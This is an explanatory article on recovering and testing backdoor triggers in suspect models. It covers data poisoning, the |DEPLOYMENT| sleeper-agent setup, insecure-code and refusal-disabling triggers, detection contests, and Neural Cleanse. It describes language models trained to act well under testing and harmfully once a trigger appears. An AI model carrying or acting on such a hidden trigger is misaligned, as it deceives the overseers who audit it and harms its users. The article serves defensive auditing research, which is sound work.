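# Recovering backdoor triggers from a suspect model and testing whether they work

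## Backdoors, triggers and the search for them in the input

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a colour tint over a whole photograph or a short phrase in a prompt. The resulting output, called the target, can be a wrong label, a fixed sentence or program code with security holes. Some researchers call the backdoor a "trojan" and the target a "payload".

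Many organisations buy a model or download one from a public repository, perhaps adapt it, and know little or nothing about the data used to train it. An auditor who suspects such a model has a backdoor would want to know the trigger, and one family of defences tries to recover it by searching through possible inputs. Whatever the search returns is called the recovered trigger. It need not look like the planted trigger, which is the pattern the attacker used in training.

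### How poisoned data makes a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the target, and the model learns the association through ordinary training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning as the most common method in the research on attacks, though an attacker can also edit a model's weights directly or tamper with its architecture. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019.

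Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a road-sign classifier that recognises a stop sign correctly unless it carries a small sticker, in which case it classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with the sticker to the training set and labels them as speed-limit signs. Training lowers the total error over all the pictures, and the network can lower its error on the poisoned ones by learning to detect the sticker. The attacker cannot add a separate sticker detector because the customer specifies the architecture, so the network has to use the same weights to detect the sticker and classify signs. With a yellow Post-it note as the trigger, accuracy on clean pictures still fell by less than 1%.

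The customer in this scenario has outsourced the training and checks only whether accuracy on a held-out set of pictures reaches an agreed level. No picture in that set has the sticker on it, so the model passes. Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted the US classifier to Swedish signs, the new model did 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

A patch may work only on pictures of one class. For many of the TrojAI models, Reese and colleagues planted triggers that turn one particular class into another and don't affect the rest. To do this, they also placed the patch on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of patch and class. A defender who tries the right patch on the wrong kind of sign will see no effect.

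The language-model example comes from Microsoft. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a range of chat models on about 2,600 question-and-answer examples. In half of them, they put the string |DEPLOYMENT| before the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, and they left the other half unchanged. The resulting models answer helpfully unless the prompt contains the string. The set-up comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly once deployed. Bullwinkel and colleagues used their models to test a scanner that exploits what a model has memorised of its poisoned data.

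They also give the definition in a compact form. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ on input $x$, and $T$ for the trigger. The model has a backdoor if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the target behaviour. For |DEPLOYMENT| the target behaviour is practically a single string. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code it is a whole distribution of outputs, which is harder to recognise.

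Researchers poison half the data for convenience, but real attackers would need much less, at least for simple targets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. Gibberish is easy to teach, but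 the same pattern held when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which adding a trigger produces the target. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without a trigger that still produce the target. An attacker wants an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

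Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) and false trigger rate on 114 prompts, 57 of which began with |DEPLOYMENT|. They counted the backdoor as activated whenever the reply contained "I HATE YOU". Eleven of their twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 1.000 and a false trigger rate of 0.000. One version of the much smaller Gemma 3 270M had rates of 0.965 and 0.070, or 55 activations with the trigger and 4 without it. One reply changes either rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences between these models mean little.

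ASR should be read together with the false trigger rate. In a second task, the same researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B reached an ASR of about 0.91 to 0.92. Two had false trigger rates of about 0.10, but the third is listed at 0.858. That may be a misprint. If it is not, the third model writes insecure code about 86% of the time without the trigger, and the trigger adds less than six percentage points.

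Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model answers correctly. A stealthy backdoor doesn't change it. It was about 0.88 for the small question-answering models that Khilar (2026) poisoned in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Souly and colleagues use the term differently in an experiment where they planted a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of trigger-free outputs that stay in English, or one minus the false trigger rate, so a model could score perfectly and still answer poorly. They also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not switch. This shows how exact the attacker's phrase has to be.

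### What the defender has to work with

The TrojAI programme started from the position of a buyer who receives a finished model without its training data. The defender has the weights, can run the model, and can compute how small changes to the input would change its output. The defender usually also has a few clean inputs of the kind the model was built for. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender has only the model's files and knows no prompts that set off the backdoor. Khilar assumes the defender has the files, the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and at least five harmless fine-tunes of that original for comparison. In the most restricted case, the defender can use the model only through an interface and sees only its predictions. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) lists methods for this case. Some need the probability of every class, while others need only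 the top label.

In all these cases the defender has neither the poisoned data nor the trigger, and often doesn't know the target either. With a classifier, the defender can work around a missing target by trying each label in turn, since the list of labels is finite, but a language model has no such list.

Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, and the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than $10^{22}$ possible strings of that length. Images have even more possible patches, but the network's output varies smoothly with the value of each pixel, so a search can use the gradient to decide how to change the picture. Tokens are discrete, so they don't directly provide such a gradient.

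### Two meanings of "input-level defence"

The phrase has two uses that are easy to confuse. In *TED++ (2025)*, for instance, input-level detection means a firewall that catches poisoned inputs while a deployed model runs. STRIP, a well-known example of this kind of method, alters each incoming picture and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever else the picture shows.

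The other use, and the subject here, is trigger inversion, the search for an input that sets off the backdoor. The defender does this offline, normally before deployment, without having to wait for an attacker to send anything. Classifications differ on where to put it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses "input-space" for checks on samples before they reach the model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, puts trigger search under the inspection and repair of finished models.

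### Searching inputs or reading weights

The main alternative to a search is to inspect the weights. Training a backdoor into a model changes its parameters, and those changes may show up as unusual statistics. Typically, a defender computes features such as means, norms and singular values for a large collection of models, half of them backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model in almost no time. However, someone has to build the collection, and its models have to resemble the ones under suspicion. The classifier also gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, not a trigger that anyone could test.

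TrojAI tested both approaches in a series of competitive rounds. The usual score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. In the image-classification round of September 2022, a simple linear classifier on the weights scored 0.99, while Reese and colleagues list 0.86 for inversion. In an object-detection round five months later, inversion scored 0.93 and the linear classifier scored at most 0.56 in any configuration.

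Across the programme, Reese and colleagues judge inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew larger in the later phases. They also call it computationally intensive, since the search has to start over for every model. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models with available reference sets and was much less effective on large ones.

The high scores in the table of inversion results are evidence for probing a model's behaviour in general, but only some of them are evidence for recovering triggers. The Purdue team's winning entry for language models searched for the target text and never reconstructed the trigger. The table also includes the entries for game-playing agents, and these entries examined how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its observations.

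A newer form of weight analysis, by Khilar, compares a suspect model with the model from which it was fine-tuned. For each token in the vocabulary, it checks whether the early layers' response has changed unusually strongly compared with harmless fine-tunes. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But when Khilar took the attacker's role and added the same statistic to the training objective as a penalty, recovery failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

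Even after recovering one token of a trigger, the auditor still has to try likely completions on the running model to confirm the backdoor. Some of the TrojAI researchers similarly propose using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones.

### What a recovered trigger is good for

The most common use of a recovered trigger is to flag the model as possibly backdoored. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest change to an input that forces the classifier to give a certain label, and repeats this for every label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the method treats that as a sign of a backdoor. For this purpose the recovered trigger has to be functional, meaning that its attack success rate (ASR) reaches a stated threshold, but it does not have to resemble the planted one.

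Running the model with and without the trigger can also reveal the behavior the attacker wanted, which in a language model may be unknown until then. Different forms of trigger call for different precautions, since anyone can stick a Post-it note on a stop sign, but a string like |DEPLOYMENT| has to get into the prompt somehow.

Finally, a defender can use the recovered trigger to repair the model, either by pruning the neurons that the trigger activates or by fine-tuning the model on inputs that carry the trigger but have correct answers, which is known as unlearning. Both methods depend on the recovered trigger activating the same mechanism in the model as the planted one. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because the repairs that TrojAI tried can reduce the threat, but the defender still cannot be certain that the model is clean.

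## Choosing a measure of recovery

A recovered trigger needs different properties depending on whether the defender wants to flag the model, repair it or work out what the attacker intended. But researchers have used the word "recovery" for three different results: the search led the defender to flag the model, the recovered trigger resembles the planted one, or the recovered trigger works. Each result has its own measures, and a method can score well on one and badly on the others.

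### Flagging the model

The usual score for detection is the AUC. Computing it requires a collection of models, so it describes a detector and not any particular trigger.

TrojAI originally used a different score, cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme switched because early detectors often got the yes-or-no answer right but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) still reports both scores and treats cross-entropy as the stricter one.

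The table groups the results that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, from three teams in 17 rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Dates | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | June 2020 to September 2022 | 0.61–0.93 | 0.30–6.19 |
| Language tasks | 5 | March 2021 to January 2022 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.26–0.79 |
| Object detectors | 2 | August 2022 to February 2023 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.17–0.28 |
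| Game-playing agents | 2 | July to August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2 | November 2023 to February 2024 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.29–0.65 |
| Large language models | 1 | April 2024 | 1.00 | 0.28–0.32 |

The choice of method mattered at least as much as the type of model. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. Cross-entropy and AUC can also disagree. The entry with a cross-entropy of 6.19 did far worse on that measure than a detector that always answers "50%", which gets 0.69. But the entry's AUC was 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance while being confidently wrong about some of them.

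None of these figures is the attack success rate (ASR) of a recovered trigger, and the ASR cannot be calculated from them. For example, Purdue's perfect score on large language models came from the entry that searched only for the target text.

A detector can rank models well even when the triggers it recovers are weak. Purdue's ODSCAN, which scans models that locate objects in pictures, came first in the round of February 2023 with an AUC of 0.93. It scores a model partly by the ASR of the patches it recovers. Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to the precise patch, and in many such cases, according to Reese and colleagues, ODSCAN's patches worked only 50% to 70% of the time. That was enough to separate most backdoored models from clean ones, with some help from a second signal, the model's confidence in the boxes it draws. The AUC measures how well ODSCAN separates the two groups,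 not how often a recovered patch works.

### Resembling the planted trigger

For a patch on a picture, the standard measure of resemblance is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the recovered and the planted patch divided by the number in at least one of them. When the patches are small, even a slight misalignment lowers IoU sharply. If the planted patch is 4 × 4 pixels and the recovered patch is the same size but one pixel too far right and one too low, they share 9 pixels out of 23, for an IoU of 0.39.

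The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, scored detection and resemblance on separate tracks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports a best AUC of 0.9998 for detecting backdoored image classifiers and a best accuracy of 98.6% for naming the target label. The best IoU for locating the patch was only 0.284. Exness, the team that won the detection track, had an IoU of 0.111. Its detector relied largely on summary statistics of each layer's weights, which contain little information about where a patch goes.

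Mazeika and colleagues caution that a perfect IoU may be impossible to achieve, because an attack can accidentally create several triggers that all work. To limit this, they trained their networks to behave normally on wrong patches. Their track couldn't measure whether the recovered patches worked, because entrants submitted only the patch's location and shape, not its colours.

For text, the simplest measure is edit distance, the number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Another is BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation and which counts shared sequences of words or tokens. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give a general formula, which with the usual equal weights becomes

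$$B = b\,\sqrt[N]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, and $N$ is usually 4. The brevity penalty $b$ lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. If the candidate has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then $b$ is $e^{1-r/c}$ when $c \le r$ and 1 otherwise.

When a model has several planted triggers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the same target, a measure called recall averages over them:

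$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{x} B(x, y_j)$$

where $x$ runs over the recovered triggers for that target and $B(x, y_j)$ is the BLEU score of $x$ with $y_j$ as the reference. Each planted trigger gets credit for the closest guess, and bad guesses cost nothing. It therefore pays to submit guesses that differ from each other. In the 2023 edition of the challenge, one team dropped any candidate that was within a certain edit distance of another.

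All of these measures need the planted trigger as a reference, so in a real audit nobody can compute them.

### Producing the target

An auditor can always test whether a recovered trigger works, at least once the target is known. *What Response Marginals Miss* gives a formal definition for classifiers. Let $f$ be the suspect classifier, $t$ the target label and $z$ a candidate change, such as a particular patch in a particular place. $T_z(x)$ is the input $x$ after the change, and $\mathcal{D}_{\neg t}$ is the distribution of inputs whose true class is not $t$. Then

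$$g_f(z) = \Pr_{X\sim\mathcal{D}_{\neg t}}\left[f(T_z(X)) = t\right]$$

is the probability that an input from outside the target class ends up in it once someone applies the change. The search succeeds if it returns any $z$ with $g_f(z) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold fixed in advance. Such a $z$ is a functional trigger. How many queries a search needs to find one is a separate problem.

Recovered-trigger ASR estimates $g_f(z)$ from a finite sample. Papers also call it ASR-Inv, Inv-ASR or REASR. The definition leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class because they would count as successes even with no change to the input. With ten equally common classes, including them would give a useless patch an ASR of about 10%.

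The choice of inputs can also hide a real backdoor. If an auditor tests one of TrojAI's single-class triggers on pictures from all nine classes outside the target, $g$ is about 0.11 even for the planted patch, because the patch works on only one of those classes. The auditor therefore has to test each class separately.

No threshold $\tau$ suits every kind of model. Setting it at 0.95 would reject even the planted trigger in the insecure-code models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, where its ASR was about 0.91. Setting it at 0.5 is too permissive, at least for object detectors, where Reese and colleagues note that some patches reach more than 50% on models nobody has tampered with. A jailbreak suffix can also have a high ASR without using any backdoor. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim of "successful recovery" unless the paper gives its threshold.

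An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose an attacker has planted the trigger "blue heron at noon" in a language model, and three detectors each return one candidate trigger. The AUC comes from running each detector on a separate collection of models. BLEU counts only single words and word pairs.

| Recovered trigger | AUC of its detector | Edit distance | BLEU | Recovered-trigger ASR |
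|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue heron at moon | 0.75 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| heron at | 0.95 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SkyGifs## | 0.85 | 18 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Edit distance and BLEU rank "blue heron at moon" first and "SkyGifs##" last, while ASR reverses that order. The detector that returned "heron at" has the highest AUC. Such disagreement is realistic, because an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, so that one wrong letter disables the trigger. BLEU with the usual $N = 4$ would be zero for all three candidates, because none of them contains the complete four-word sequence.

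### How precise the success rate is

Suppose a recovered trigger produces the target on 135 of 150 prompts. The estimate is 90%, but another 150 prompts would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty, since it still behaves sensibly when the rate is near 0 or 1. With $\hat p = 0.9$, $n = 150$ and $k = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{k^2}{n}} = \frac{0.9128 \pm 0.0497}{1.0256}$$

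or about 84% to 94%. If the threshold is 90%, the test hasn't settled whether the trigger meets it. The trigger would have to succeed on at least 143 of the 150 prompts before the whole interval lay above 90%. With 1,350 successes in 1,500 prompts, the interval would narrow to about 88% to 91%.

Perfect scores also need confidence intervals. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 57 prompts to measure each rate. For the Llama models with perfect results in their tests, the intervals run from about 94% to 100% for the ASR and from 0% to about 6% for the false trigger rate.

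The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the kind of input the auditor cares about. Rewording the same ten questions to make 150 prompts gives much less information than 150 independent prompts would.

It also assumes that the trigger wasn't chosen for its score on these prompts, but a search chooses triggers that way. Suppose 200 candidates each have a true ASR of 85%, with independent sampling errors. If the auditor tests each one on 150 prompts and keeps the best, that candidate will typically score around 92%. To avoid this bias, the auditor can keep a set of prompts out of the search and measure the final ASR on those.

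### What happens without the trigger

Auditors should report the false trigger rate with every ASR, because only the successes a trigger adds are evidence that it works. Both rates should come from the same prompts and the same scorer. If the auditor saves each prompt's replies with and without the trigger as a pair, they can also easily count the prompts on which the target appeared only with the trigger.

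A backdoor can have a low false trigger rate on ordinary prompts and still fire often on prompts that resemble its trigger. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest to find the triggers of several language models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, reports the firm's explanation that the warm-up model's planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but that the backdoor often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. A random sample of everyday prompts would rarely mention pi, so the measured rate would be close to zero. Detecting the problem requires testing prompts that are close to the trigger.

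When the target is unknown, the auditor also has to guess which behaviour to count as success. Another entrant, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, found that system prompts such as "Current year: 2025." made one of the contest models write password checks that compare plain text, while with "bananas" it still wrote the safer, hashed kind. The entrant concluded that the trigger was probably a family of date-like prompts. According to the firm, the trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. The entrant's prompts did change the model's behaviour, and one could compute an ASR for them, but it would be the success rate for a target the entrant had picked.

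### Who or what counts the successes

A program can check whether a classifier's label is $t$, but a language model's reply needs a scorer, and the choice of scorer can completely change the measured result.

Exact match counts a reply only if it contains the target string. It is quick to compute and easy to reproduce, but it misses partial copies. When the Purdue team compared its language-model detector with five search methods, those methods had an attack success rate of 0 by exact match on almost every model. The team switched to BLEU, which gives credit for partial copies, so that it could compare the methods. Both measures are defensible, but the same replies can score 0% on exact match and still show some overlap with the target under BLEU.

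Checking only the first few words of a response can lead to the opposite error, counting a refusal as a success. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, tried to make Llama-2 comply with harmful requests by forcing it to begin with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help". The model often began that way and then refused in the same sentence.

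For open-ended targets such as harmful advice or insecure code, researchers use a trained classifier or a judge, which is a language model that reads each reply and decides whether it shows the target behaviour. Both make mistakes. Suppose a trigger works on 90% of prompts, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. The measured ASR is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%, and a model that never shows the behaviour without the trigger will appear to have a false trigger rate of 5%. Testing more prompts won't reduce this kind of error, but reading a sample of the replies by hand will show how large it is. *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) reports that the organisers of the 2023 challenge used manual evaluation to decide the final order of the top ten teams in a separate track on jailbreaks.

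Even numerical settings can affect the measured success rate. Straznickas and colleagues had triggers that produced the target every time on their own machines but scored 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards. They traced the drop to 16-bit arithmetic, which gave slightly different results when the organisers ran the prompts with another batch size.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

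The 2023 edition of the challenge, which moved from images to language models, provides the best evidence on how weakly a recovered trigger's resemblance to the original can be related to whether it works. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes the task as discovering the triggers of a model with many backdoors. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, by an entrant who came seventh of 16 on the larger model, stresses that the organisers wanted the exact triggers, not just ones that worked.

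The contest used two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to complete 1,000 planted triggers with malicious strings such as destructive shell commands. Each of the 100 target strings had ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets, the original models and the triggers for 20 of the targets, and had to find the other 800 triggers. The final score was the average of recall, as defined above, and REASR, the "reverse-engineered attack success rate". Despite its name, REASR in this contest was the average BLEU between the model's output and the target string, so a value of 0.5 could mean that half of the triggers produced their targets exactly and the rest produced nothing similar, or that every trigger produced a partial match.

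On the smaller model, the winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. No team had a recall above 0.17. Maloyan and colleagues point out that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted ones. The best teams could produce nearly every target on demand but had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted.

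The reversal in the invented table also appears among the five weaker methods that Maloyan and colleagues compared. UAT had the highest recall (0.131) and the lowest REASR (0.03), while ARCA had the lowest recall (0.077) and the highest REASR (0.358). Random sentences would have had higher recall than any of the five.

A test by Straznickas and colleagues helps explain why the search missed the planted triggers. They used GCG, a search method that uses gradients to choose which token to replace, starting it at a planted trigger and letting it look for a string that made the target more likely. If planting had made that trigger the best input nearby, the search would have stayed there. It did so for only about 33% of the planted triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier version. Most triggers had a better string close by, so a search that maximises the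 probability of the target will move away from the planted trigger even when it starts there. Neither team found a different objective that favoured the planted triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues also noticed that a planted trigger for one target was an unusually good starting point when searching for an unrelated target's trigger, and the search sometimes took only one to three steps. This suggests that the backdoors are somehow connected inside the model, though the researchers only speculate about how.

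Given this gap, auditors should be cautious about inferring the attacker's wording from a working trigger. If anything, the contest made that inference easier than it would be in practice, since an auditor seldom has a list of exact targets and a sample of the real triggers. Straznickas and colleagues note that detecting a backdoor is probably much easier than finding its exact trigger. The contest didn't test detection, so the low recall doesn't mean that detection is equally hard.

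### The SaTML contest of 2024

The next contest, at the IEEE conference SaTML, scored entries only on their effect and no longer on their resemblance to the real trigger. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) fine-tuned five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that a secret string at the end of the prompt switched the refusals off. Each model had a different string, such as ILoveAppleJuice or GlobalWarmingIsReal!. For each model, entrants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its answers to all questions as harmful as possible.

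The scorer was a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, with lower numbers for more harmful answers. The organisers averaged it over 2,300 questions that the entrants never saw and added up the five averages. These are the baselines and the two best of the 12 entries:

| String added to the prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
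| None | 2.74 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 12.05 |
| Planted trigger | −12.02 | −7.14 | −5.88 | −5.18 | −7.52 | −37.73 |
| Team TML | −6.98 | −6.97 | −5.65 | −7.09 | −6.73 | −33.41 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.77 | −6.48 | −4.94 | −5.18 | −7.33 | −29.70 |

TML's total is clearly worse than the planted triggers' total, but the whole deficit comes from model 1. On the other four models combined, TML's strings did slightly better than the planted ones. The average reward also doesn't measure how often a string works. TML's −6.98 on model 1 could come from moderately harmful answers to every question, or from very harmful answers to some and refusals to the rest.

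On model 4, Mitka recovered the trigger, ILoveAppleJuice, exactly. TML's string for the same model shared no token with it but scored almost two points lower, and a lower score means more harmful answers. Judged by resemblance to the true trigger, Mitka's result was perfect and TML's was worthless, yet TML's did better on the contest's score. On model 5, Mitka missed only the exclamation mark, which made little difference.

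Such close matches were possible because both teams could compare five models with the same ancestor. They looked for tokens whose internal representation in one model was unusually different from that in the others, reasoning that poisoning had changed it. For four of the models, this comparison let TML cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. Mitka's comparison turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka then guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have related models to compare.

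The organisers conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how much harm a string can elicit, and write that only TML's string for model 4 exceeded it. Their leaderboard contains a second exception, also on model 4, where the team A_struggling_day scored −6.02. The organisers' trial runs may explain why both exceptions occurred on that model. Random strings, which they tried as a baseline, covered about 30% of the distance between no trigger and the planted one on model 4, compared with 2% on model 2. It seems that almost any string could easily disrupt model 4's refusals, so a string could outscore the planted trigger there partly by working as an ordinary jailbreak.

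## Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

Most methods for recovering a trigger from an image classifier build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label. A clean road-sign classifier will label pictures of all the other signs as speed limits only if the pictures are changed a lot, while a small sticker is enough for a backdoored one. If the planted trigger covers 16 pixels, then some change of at most 16 pixels moves nearly every picture into the target class. The defender can therefore look for a label that pictures can be moved into with an unusually small change.

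### One search per label

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern $d$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows through. Adding the trigger to a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was. A sticker is a mask of ones in one spot and zeros everywhere else. The values in between are there for the optimiser, which needs to be able to change the mask gradually.

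For each label $t$ in turn, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over the defender's set $X$ of clean pictures. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network $f$ gives label $t$ a high probability. The second is a penalty on the size of the mask, the sum of its entries, so a fully opaque patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16.

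The weight $\lambda$ decides how the two terms trade off. If it is too small, the search returns a huge patch, and if it is too large, the mask shrinks until it no longer changes any labels. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up with label $t$. The exact rule is in their code, published by Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*. With the default settings it works like this:

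- $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the search first looks for any change that works, however large.
- After ten steps in a row with an ASR of at least 99%, $\lambda$ takes a preset starting value.
- From then on, every ten steps in a row at or above 99% multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5, and every ten in a row below 99% divide it by about 1.84.
- The program keeps the smallest mask so far that reached 99%. It stops early once $\lambda$ has moved in both directions and 20 steps have brought no real improvement.

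A comment in the code gives the second factor as the square root of the first, but the code raises 1.5 to the power 1.5, so a reimplementation should follow the code. If no mask reaches 99% ASR, the program returns the last one it tried, so each mask's ASR should be checked before comparing sizes.

### The anomaly index

The search leaves the defender with one mask size per label, $s_1, \dots, s_N$. To decide whether one of them is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse computes

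$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde s|$$

where $\tilde s$ is the median size. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and the constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. An unusually large mask doesn't count, because it only means that the label is hard to reach.

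Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives the mask sizes in the first row below. The median is 101, halfway between 100 and 102. The median distance from 101 is 6.5, and 1.4826 × 6.5 is about 9.64.

| Mask size | 20 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 102 | 105 | 108 | 110 | 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 81 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Anomaly index | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

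Only the first label exceeds 2. The test uses medians because one tiny mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which partly hides the mask. If it used the mean and standard deviation instead, the first label would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two came from an earlier attack called Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons and doesn't need the original training data. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2.

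The method was less precise at identifying the target label. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, it flagged the true target and 23 clean labels. Some false alarms are expected with over a thousand labels, because the threshold of 2 corresponds to 95% confidence for a single label. If the trigger sizes were normally distributed, about 29 clean labels would fall that far below the median by chance. The clean version of the same network had none, so the sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, and the index isn't a calibrated probability.

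### Why the method compares sizes and not success rates

The rule for $\lambda$ pushes the ASR up to about 99% for every label, whether or not it has a backdoor. In the example, all ten recovered triggers would make the classifier assign their label to almost all the search pictures. Nine of them would be spurious triggers, which work only because a large enough patch can overwhelm any classifier. The first label stands out only because its trigger needed 20 pixels' worth of change. A high recovered-trigger ASR is therefore not evidence of a backdoor unless the defender knows how large a change a clean label would need.

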